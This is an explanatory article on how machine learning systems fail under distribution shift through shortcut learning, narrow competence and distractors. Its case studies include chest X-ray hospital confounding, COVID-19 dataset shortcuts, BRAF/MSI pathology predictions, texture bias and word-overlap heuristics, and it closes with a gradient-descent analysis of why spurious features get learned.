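# How machine learning systems fail outside their training data: narrow competence, spurious features and irrelevant inputs

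## What does it mean to fail outside the training data?

Machine learning makes software from examples. To build a program that recognises cats, a developer collects photographs labelled with the right answers, and an optimisation procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. Programs made this way classify medical scans, play games, steer robots and write text. They can all do very well on new examples that resemble the old ones and then do badly, sometimes no better than chance, when the setting changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that classifies cows well when they stand on grass but poorly when they appear elsewhere.

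The *training distribution* is the source of a system's training examples, including that source's patterns and biases. Data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they come from a systematically different source. *Distribution shift* is the change between the data a system was trained on and the data it gets in use. A system fails outside its training data when it fails after such a shift, usually after passing every check on data from the original source.

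### How developers fit and test a model

Take a classifier for photographs. Each training example is a pair: an input $x$ (a grid of pixel values) and a label $y$ ("cat"). The model $f$ is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training runs $x$ through the formula, compares the output with $y$, and computes a loss $\ell$, which measures how wrong the output is. It then shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this over small batches of examples. The quantity it drives down is the average loss over all $n$ examples:

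$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and choosing the model that minimises it is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). The Dive into Deep Learning chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that the developer's real goal is a low expected loss over the whole population of cases. Nobody has the whole population, so the average over the examples stands in for the expected loss.

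The formula does not constrain how $f$ arrives at its answers. A *feature* is any property of the input that a system can use to predict, such as an animal's outline, its colour, or the carpet it is sitting on. ERM does not penalise a system for using the carpet if doing so lowers the average loss.

A model with enough parameters can reach a low training loss just by memorising the examples, so developers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This *i.i.d. test* (for "independent and identically distributed") uses new examples from the same source as the training data, and it detects pure memorisation very well.

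A held-out test can't catch much else because the data is split at random. If you shuffle a set of photographs and divide it in two, both halves have the same peculiarities. If every dog was photographed indoors, a rule that identifies dogs by detecting carpet can pass the test. The textbook describes a startup that had blood samples from older male patients and healthy university students. A classifier could have separated those groups almost perfectly by age or diet, and it would have done as well on a randomly chosen test set.

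### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues used a toy example simple enough to analyze completely. They trained a three-layer neural network, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance dropped to the level of random guessing on pictures where position no longer indicated the category.

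At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), or by position, which is the rule this network had learned. All three rules pass the i.i.d. test, so the i.i.d. score can't distinguish them. Nothing in the pictures favours shape, although a person would take the task to be about shape. Three members of the team write in an essay, The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, that position and shape are both valid solutions given the training setup, so there was no reason to expect the network to learn shape.

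A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. The network's architecture is part of this bias. A convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture.

How far accuracy falls depends on the test. A rule that uses only position gets half the answers right when the positions are random. If the test swaps the stars' and moons' positions, the same rule gets every answer wrong. If the test keeps the positions and randomises the sizes, the position rule still scores perfectly, but the pixel-counting rule fails. An OOD test exposes only rules that depend on what the test changes.

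Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into four classes, each contained in the one before. For each class, the table gives a rule that belongs to it but to none of the later classes.

| Class | Example | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | New pictures, positions random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Answer "star" if there is any white pixel | Fails | Fails | Fails |
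| Training solutions | Store each training picture with its label | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| I.i.d. solutions | Go by position | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Intended solution | Go by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes |

(The white-pixel rule fails because moons contain white pixels too, so it answers "star" every time.)

Shape here is a *core feature*, one that bears on the answer in every setting where the system is meant to work. Position is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not in all of those settings. The position rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that passes an i.i.d. test by using spurious features but fails an OOD test.

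In these definitions, whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is meant to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The water in the background is spurious if the task is to identify the bird, but if the task is to classify the habitat in the same photographs, the water is core and the bird is spurious. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water, from correlations that the sampling created, as when only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature. A model can build a shortcut on either kind.

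Formal definitions vary, and the differences aren't only cosmetic. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, call a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, and if it carries no such information in use:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(use)}$$

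Here $\perp$ stands for statistical independence. Taken strictly, this narrower definition excludes the stars and moons example, because shape already determines the answer and position adds no information. It does fit cases in which the core feature is noisy or incomplete and the spurious one supplies some of the missing information, which makes the shortcut look like a real improvement. The wider definition above covers both situations. In the paper's experiment, a model predicting how two search algorithms would compare had an $R^2$ (the share of variation its predictions explain) of 0.85 on ordinary test problems, but 0.23 after a rescaling of the inputs that has no effect on either algorithm.

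These failures are often called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% when nobody present did. The horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head at the right number of taps. Exhibitions never exposed this because the questioner was in plain view and knew the answer. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the name in the title of their survey of the field, *The Clever Hans Mirage*.

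### Spurious features, narrow competence and distractors

Relying on a spurious feature is only one way to fail outside the training data. People often use the same words for two others.

*Narrow competence* is skill that holds only for inputs close to those in the training set. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the whole image. The training set had no such pictures. The detector may have used sensible features of faces at ordinary distances, with no misleading cue involved, but training had never constrained what it would do with a face that has no background around it.

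A *distractor* is material added to an input that does not change the correct answer, such as an irrelevant sentence in a word problem or a little noise in a photograph. The natural way to test its effect is to compare the system's answers to the same item with and without it. If the answers differ, the distractor caused the difference.

These labels overlap because "distractor" describes a change to the input, while the other two describe what is wrong with the system. Geirhos and colleagues argue that many failures under noise or rotation happen because the change interferes with a shortcut feature the network depends on. That is plausible for images, but a system could also fail on padded inputs through narrow competence, simply because it never saw any in training. Showing that a distractor causes errors doesn't establish which of the two problems is responsible.

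The distinction affects which examples a developer needs. To correct for a spurious feature, the developer needs examples where the cue appears without the usual answer, or the answer without the cue, such as empty meadows and cows on beaches. Narrow competence requires examples from the region missing from the training data, and it doesn't matter much whether they also separate a cue from its usual answer.

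All of these differ from overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training examples and therefore fails on new examples from the same source. An i.i.d. test reveals overfitting, and more data from that source generally reduces it. But more data from the same source won't remove a shortcut if every new photograph of a cow also has grass in it. A network with a shortcut does generalise in the ordinary sense. The star-and-moon network applied its position rule to new pictures without difficulty, but it failed, as Geirhos and colleagues put it, "to generalise in the intended direction".

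### Kinds of distribution shift

Textbooks sort shifts by which part of the data changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives an everyday example of each.

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs gets cartoons of cats and dogs.
- *Label shift*: the answers change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. A model infers diseases from symptoms, and one disease becomes more common.
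- *Concept shift*: the relation between input and answer changes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right word for the same drink depends on where the model is in use.

A cow on a beach is hard to classify in this scheme because the answer depends on what counts as the input. It is covariate shift if the input is the whole picture, because the pictures have changed but a cow is still a cow. If the input is only the background, the relation between input and answer has changed, since sand now goes with "cow". A system that relies on the background is in the second situation, even though its developer believes it is in the first.

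Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, offer a division that fits the failures above more closely. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of the training and test data, and let $z$ range over the features that do not determine the label. Some values of $z$ occur on one side only; call that set $\mathcal{S}$. Others occur on both sides, perhaps with a different relation to the label; call that set $\mathcal{T}$. The authors then define *diversity shift* and *correlation shift*:

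$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}\lvert p(z)-q(z)\rvert\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\lvert p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\rvert\,dz$$

Correlation shift and diversity shift both lie between 0 and 1. In the stars and moons example, suppose objects appear equally often in each of the four corners, in both training and test. Randomising which object goes where in the test gives a correlation shift of 0.5, and swapping the stars and moons gives 1. The diversity shift is 0 in both cases. If the test instead puts every object in the centre, where no training picture had one, the correlation shift is 0 and the diversity shift is 1.

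Shifts can be hard to spot by eye. The researchers measured a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a variant that looks virtually the same to a person. But their scheme assumes that every value of the core features in the test also occurred in training, so it leaves out harder tests of the core skill, such as adding longer numbers than any in the training set.

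### Averages and worst groups

Even without any shift, a high average accuracy can hide a shortcut. Suppose that in 95 of 100 bird photographs the background matches the bird (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and in five it doesn't. A rule that classifies by background scores 95% on average but 0% on the five exceptions. A rule that classifies by the bird itself might get 88 of the 95 and four of the five right, for an average of 92%. If the loss counts errors, ERM picks the background rule, and so would anyone ranking the two by average accuracy.

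*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst: 0% for the background rule and 80% for the bird rule. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Clever Hans survey, write the corresponding loss with a group $g$ for each combination of label and spurious attribute:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(f)=\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

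Worst-group accuracy matters even if the goal is high average accuracy, because the mix of groups can change. If half the photographs in use show a bird against the "wrong" background, the background rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, while the bird rule's drops only from 92% to about 86%. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, the average can't fall below the worst-group accuracy, whatever the mix.

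That guarantee covers only groups that someone has thought to label and that occur in the test set. Five photographs are also very few for estimating accuracy, since one more mistake would lower the bird rule's accuracy from 80% to 60%.

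## Which irrelevant features have trained systems been caught using?

Developers can't read a neural network's decision rule from its parameters, so researchers work out indirectly which features a system relies on. They test it on data from another source, delete a suspected feature or add it to other inputs, or calculate how well a rule using only that feature would score.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

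Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They reported that no one had yet tested whether such networks work at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, and Indiana University's patient-care network. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

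They measured each network by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen film with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1.

| Training films | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
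| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films. It was not much better at either hospital than a network trained only on that hospital's films. The higher pooled score comes only from comparisons between a film from one hospital and a film from the other, and a network can get most of those comparisons right by recognising the hospital.

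It is possible to work out how far that alone would go. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia films that come from Mount Sinai (about 0.915) and $b$ the share of pneumonia-free films that do (about 0.201). Take a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film and can't separate two films from the same hospital, so that it gets half credit for those pairs:

$$\text{AUC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac{a-b}{2}\approx 0.857$$

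Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test films. The rule doesn't look at the lungs at all.

A network trained only to identify which hospital a film came from was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. Heat maps of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted, among other things, the laterality markers, the letters on a film that mark left or right.

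That still doesn't prove that the pneumonia networks used the hospital to make their predictions, so the researchers tested it. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different splits of the cases between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test films from the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, its score on films from those hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. A preprint of the same work, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports that the more the rates differed, the more the networks exploited the difference.

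The shortcut inflated the jointly trained network's score at the hospitals it was trained on more than it hurt its performance elsewhere. That network had the highest Indiana score of the three, and the two single-hospital networks did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospitals. Indiana also had only 39 films with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around the jointly trained network's score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

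The problem can also arise within a single hospital. If one scanner serves intensive care and another serves outpatients, then which scanner took the image predicts disease, according to the preprint. The direction of the X-ray beam can also predict disease, since patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed from the front. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), researchers trained a pneumonia classifier to ignore the beam's direction, and its predictions at outside hospitals improved.

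### COVID-19 and the origin of the picture

In 2020 many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Films of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took them from one collection and films of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind, using 408 positive images that volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 NIH films as negatives. Any systematic difference between the two collections then separates infected from uninfected patients perfectly, whereas the source of a film at Zech's hospitals was only a strong hint of the diagnosis.

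DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the way the published studies had. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the same mixture, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

A drop like that can have other causes, and the researchers checked several. Simpler models had the same gap, so network size didn't explain it. Journal figures tend to show visible disease, but the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The gap remained even when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

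The team then looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output, sometimes picked out the lungs, but they also picked out laterality markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on the figures, and the edges of the image. The team also used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other, to make COVID-negative films resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably gave the altered films the opposite label.

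The most direct evidence came from editing films by hand. When the researchers swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative film, the marker style more common among positives raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the film also raised the odds, because the two collections differed in how patients were positioned.

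The team expected the Spanish data to be safer because the positives and negatives came from one region. Networks trained on them also failed on X-rays from outside the dataset. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups were collected over different years.

Testing at another hospital can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network can use sex as a cue and still perform well at the second hospital. For this reason, the team concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease, even though half of it remained at the other hospital. They inferred this from several experiments and did not measure the share directly.

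Later researchers tested datasets instead of networks. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each test for one suspected cue, such as image sharpness. If a detector can separate positive from negative X-rays, that cue is available as a shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The result covers only the cues that the detectors were built to find.

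*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading the scans, and it names shortcut learning as one major reason.

### A photographer's tag and a story about tanks

The best-known case outside medicine is a horse classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heat maps to trace an image classifier's output back to individual pixels. For some horse pictures, the pixels that mattered most formed a line of text in a corner, the tag of a photographer who had supplied many of the horse pictures in the collection.

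The classifier stopped recognising those pictures as horses when the tag was erased, and it labelled a picture of a car "horse" when the tag was pasted onto it. The ordinary test had not revealed the problem because its pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. Steinmann and colleagues also list this kind of failure, called Clever Hans behaviour, in anomaly detection, where a system looks for unusual cases.

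People often illustrate the same point with an unverified story about tanks. In the story, an army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It passed its test on held-out photographs and then failed in the field. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. People who tell the story disagree about the details and don't cite a published experiment. Something similar could easily have happened, but the chest X-ray example is based on real data.

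### Word overlap

Text has no pixels to highlight, so researchers looking for shortcuts tend to guess one first and then write examples on which it would fail. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models usually learned this task from MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) proposed three crude rules that a model might learn. Here is each rule with an example of how it fails.

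| Rule: answer "it follows" if the second sentence... | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first (lexical overlap) | The judge thanked the lawyer. | The lawyer thanked the judge. |
| is an unbroken run of words from the first (subsequence) | The nurse near the boys laughed. | The boys laughed. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first (constituent) | If the guests left, the band stopped. | The guests left. |

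All three rules work for common kinds of sentence. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer and went home" implies "The judge thanked the lawyer". A model can therefore score well on an ordinary test even if its answers depend little on who did what to whom.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, after the horse, with many pairs on which the rules give the wrong answer. Models trained on MNLI performed very poorly on it, including BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best available.

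The three rules would produce these errors, and McCoy and colleagues take them as a sign that the models had adopted those rules. Narrow competence could also contribute. If MNLI contains few pairs like the ones in the table, training did little to determine how a model would handle them, and the model may simply default to word overlap. The two explanations are hard to separate because the pairs that expose the shortcut are also the ones missing from the training data.

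### A gene mutation and its usual companion

A marker on an X-ray has nothing to do with disease, but cancer researchers face a harder version of the problem, in which the misleading feature is a medical fact about the patient.

Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tumour under a microscope. Some treatments depend on the tumour's molecular traits, called biomarkers, which normally require a separate laboratory test. Several groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the slide image alone, which would be faster and cheaper. In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined leading methods on samples from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

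The main example concerns BRAF, a gene whose mutations help drive some cancers. *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a March 2026 statement from the University of Warwick, explains that BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a buildup of copying errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A network that has learned to recognise signs of MSI can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well without detecting any effect of the mutations themselves on the tissue.

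An invented example shows how well this can work. Suppose 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and 75 of those carry the mutation, as do 50 of the other 850. A network that detects MSI perfectly and nothing else will flag 60% of the mutated tumours (75 of 125) and about 9% of the rest (75 of 875). By the formula used above for the hospitals, its AUC is about 0.76.

Within the 150 tumours with MSI, the same network gives every tumour the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The same happens among the 850 without MSI. A network that had found a visible effect of the mutation would still be able to tell tumours with the mutation from those without it in each group.

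Dawood, Minhas and colleagues ran this kind of check on the real models by measuring performance within *stratified subgroups*, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially, although the statement gives no figures. The models may still have used some real signal alongside the shortcut.

They also compared the networks with a very simple baseline, *tumour grade*, which is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks and is already recorded by hospitals. For certain biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored around 75%, so most of what looked like molecular detection was available from the grade.

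Whether this matters depends on how a hospital would use the prediction. A correlated trait may be good enough for choosing which samples to send for laboratory testing first, and the Warwick researchers accept uses like that. But the model is most likely to be wrong about patients who have the mutation without MSI, and a doctor who relied on it might choose the wrong treatment for them.

Slides also contain clues that are less biological. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes how Bustos and colleagues identified three sources of bias: the project a sample belonged to, the individual patient's spot, and the glass slide that held many patients' samples. All three are similar to the hospital in Zech's X-rays.

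### Texture and shape

Texture is less clearly an irrelevant feature, since fur is good evidence of a cat. The question is whether a system can still recognise a cat when the texture is missing or belongs to something else, as people can from the outline.

Geirhos, Bethge and colleagues used computer-generated *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, to test whether image classifiers rely more on shape or texture. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat with an elephant's cracked grey skin, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane covered in clock faces. People shown hundreds of these images almost always named the shape, while four classifiers tended to name the texture, answering "elephant", "can" or "clock".

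*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) offers a reason why training allows networks to rely on texture. Earlier work had found that a model restricted to small patches of each photograph could still classify ImageNet images well. Local texture carries enough information for the task, so the task doesn't require a network to put the parts of an object together.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that networks use local pieces of shape, such as a corner or a curve, but not the overall form. The network they tested could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, though it got some solid silhouettes right. When they filled silhouettes with the surface of another object, shape had some influence on the network's answers for man-made objects and little or none for animals.

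Researchers have since disputed how much the cue-conflict test shows. An image of a cat with elephant skin forces a choice between shape and texture that ordinary photographs almost never require. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that the test measures which cue wins when the two disagree, not how much everyday recognition depends on each. A network may represent an object's shape internally even if texture decides its final answer. The measured preference also varies with the training data and with details of the test, such as how recognisable each cue is and which labels count as correct.

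The alternative is to remove one cue at a time, as in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The researchers cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffle the pieces to destroy the overall shape, rotate smaller patches to disrupt local shape, blur the picture to reduce texture, and convert it to grey to remove colour. The drop in accuracy indicates how much the network needed that cue. The researchers reject the 2018 conclusion that these networks are biased towards texture.

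*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a study from May 2026, helps explain how both sides can be partly right. It reports results for five top-performing networks on a new set of cue-conflict images. When only the outer contour showed the shape, the networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so "biased towards texture" would be a strange description of them. People asked to name the shape did so correctly in 87% of trials. The comparison is inexact because the networks received no instructions, but they identified either shape or texture in only 61% of trials. On this evidence, the networks' main weakness was poor recognition of shape, which a preference score would not reveal because it only compares the two cues with each other.

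In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in *iScience*, with similar results. It covered more than 200 networks with many different designs and training methods. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which preserved the inner details but destroyed the usual contour.

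No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on overall shape alone, as ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) also reports. Models trained on images together with text came closer to human performance overall, but lost that advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or presented it alone.

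Black silhouettes avoid the objection to cue-conflict images because they contain no competing texture. But people see silhouettes on road signs and in picture books, while a network's training photographs may include very few. Some of the network's deficit on silhouettes could therefore come from narrow competence and have little to do with texture.

A follow-up experiment gives a better idea of what the networks were using. The researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed. They labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail, all of which consist of small crossing lines. The unfamiliarity of the images alone would not explain why the errors matched the filling so well.

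In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on highly fragmented outlines of everyday things such as bananas and shovels. Most of the networks did far worse than the people, and only those trained on billions of images began to approach human performance.

Training can reduce the preference for texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks trained on images in a sequence modelled on the development of human sight came close to human levels of shape bias in cue-conflict tests. This shows that the preference isn't inherent to neural networks. It doesn't establish that these networks would recognise a bare silhouette or a cat shape filled with crosses, because that takes more than preferring shape when shape and texture conflict.

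### How people knew that the features were wrong

All these features predicted the answer in the developers' data. The photographer's tag did go with horses, and a film from Mount Sinai was more likely to show pneumonia. A system scores better on an ordinary test by using such features, so a person had to object to them, using knowledge that the labels didn't contain. A radiologist knows that the letter on a film has no bearing on the lungs, and anyone who reads English knows that swapping the judge and the lawyer changes the meaning.

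Whether a feature is spurious can depend on what the system is for, as with the waterbirds and their habitat. If a pneumonia detector served only NIH and Mount Sinai, and their pneumonia rates stayed the same, the hospital would be legitimate evidence about a patient, much as age is. It becomes a spurious feature once someone wants to use the detector in Indiana or to have it report what is visible in the lungs.

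The published cases are also skewed towards features that people can name. Researchers have found skin-lesion classifiers that responded to rulers in the photographs, and models that answered questions about an image without receiving it. A ruler is easy to notice once a heat map highlights it, but a slight difference in sharpness between two collections is much harder to see. The COVIDx shortcut was found only because somebody thought to build a detector for it. The known cases therefore give little idea of how common shortcuts are, since they would not include any that use a feature nobody has thought of.

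## Why does training settle on a feature that does not matter?

One reason is that ordinary training (ERM) rewards any feature that helps predict the label, including a spurious one that makes up for a noisy core feature. Zech's networks probably used the hospital in this way, since a lung X-ray doesn't always show whether a patient has pneumonia.

But networks also use spurious features when the core feature is always right. A bird's body is enough to tell a waterbird from a landbird, so a network could in principle reach zero training error without using the water. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, helps explain why the network uses the water anyway.

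### A worked example with two features

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The core feature $x_c$ always equals $y$. The spurious feature $x_s$ equals $3y$ in 95% of cases and $-3y$ in the other 5% (the exceptions). The model computes $f(x)=w_c x_c+w_s x_s$ and answers with the sign of the result. Its *margin* on an example is $m=y f(x)$, which is positive if the answer is right and larger if the model is more confident in the right answer.

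The usual loss for this kind of task is the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. For a step of size $\eta$, gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\eta\cdot\text{average of }\ \sigma(-m)\,y\,x,\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, sets how much each example counts. It is close to 1 for an example the model gets badly wrong, ½ for an example with a margin of zero, and close to 0 for an example the model gets confidently right.

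If both weights start at zero, every margin is zero and every example counts ½. The first step is therefore proportional to

$$\Delta w_c=\tfrac12\cdot 1=0.5,\qquad \Delta w_s=\tfrac12\,(0.95\cdot 3-0.05\cdot 3)=1.35$$

The less reliable feature gets the larger weight because its values are three times as large. With a step of size 1, the common examples have a margin of 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55 and the exceptions have a margin of 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55, so the model gets every exception wrong.

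Here is what happens with smaller steps, of size 0.1, over a longer run (the later values are approximate).

| Steps | $w_c$ | $w_s$ | Margin, common examples | Margin, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 2.8 | −1.8 |
| 230 | 1.85 | 0.62 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.7 | 0.49 | 12.2 | 9.2 |

For the first 30 steps, the model grows more confident in its wrong answers on the exceptions. After that, the common examples contribute so little to the weight updates that the rare exceptions start to pull the weights back. The model doesn't get the exceptions right until about step 230. Until then, its average accuracy stays at exactly 95%, so a developer watching only that number could easily conclude that training had finished.

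### Rare counterexamples and stopping time

By the table's last row, the weights are approaching a known direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the direction of its weights converge to the *largest-margin* direction. This is the direction of the smallest weights (by the sum of their squares) that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

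In the worked example, the common examples require $w_c+3w_s\ge 1$ and the exceptions require $w_c-3w_s\ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0), which drop the spurious feature. If the training data contain no exceptions, only the first condition applies, and the smallest weights are (0.1, 0.3). These give every training example a margin of 1, but any exception that turns up later has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model gets it wrong. More training on the same data won't help.

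A single exception in a million examples would change the solution from (0.1, 0.3) to (1, 0), because the solution depends on which kinds of example occur, not on how often they occur. Their frequency does affect how long training takes. If one example in 200 were an exception, instead of one in 20, the model would need more than ten times as many steps to get the exceptions right.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a general version of this example, in which the spurious feature has size $B$ and agrees with the label with probability $p$. The first training step changes the spurious feature's weight in proportion to $(2p-1)B$. After that, the feature's contribution to the output, relative to the core feature's, shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, and more slowly for larger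 $p$.

That is so slow that after a million steps in the worked example, the spurious feature still contributes about 14% as much to the output as the core feature does. Its weight levels off at about 0.49, while the core weight keeps growing. The model now gets all the training examples right, but it would still misclassify an input with a spurious value ten times larger than any in training and pointing the wrong way (10.7 − 0.49 × 30 is negative).

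Nagarajan and colleagues also tested whether neural networks are affected by how often a spurious cue agrees with the label, even when nothing else changes. They made two copies of a set of images and added a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Because the duplicates added nothing new, the largest-margin solution stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

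### Why longer training often isn't enough

In more realistic data, the largest-margin solution can itself use the spurious feature. When it does, training for longer doesn't fix the problem, although the worked example suggests that longer training and a few counterexamples are enough.

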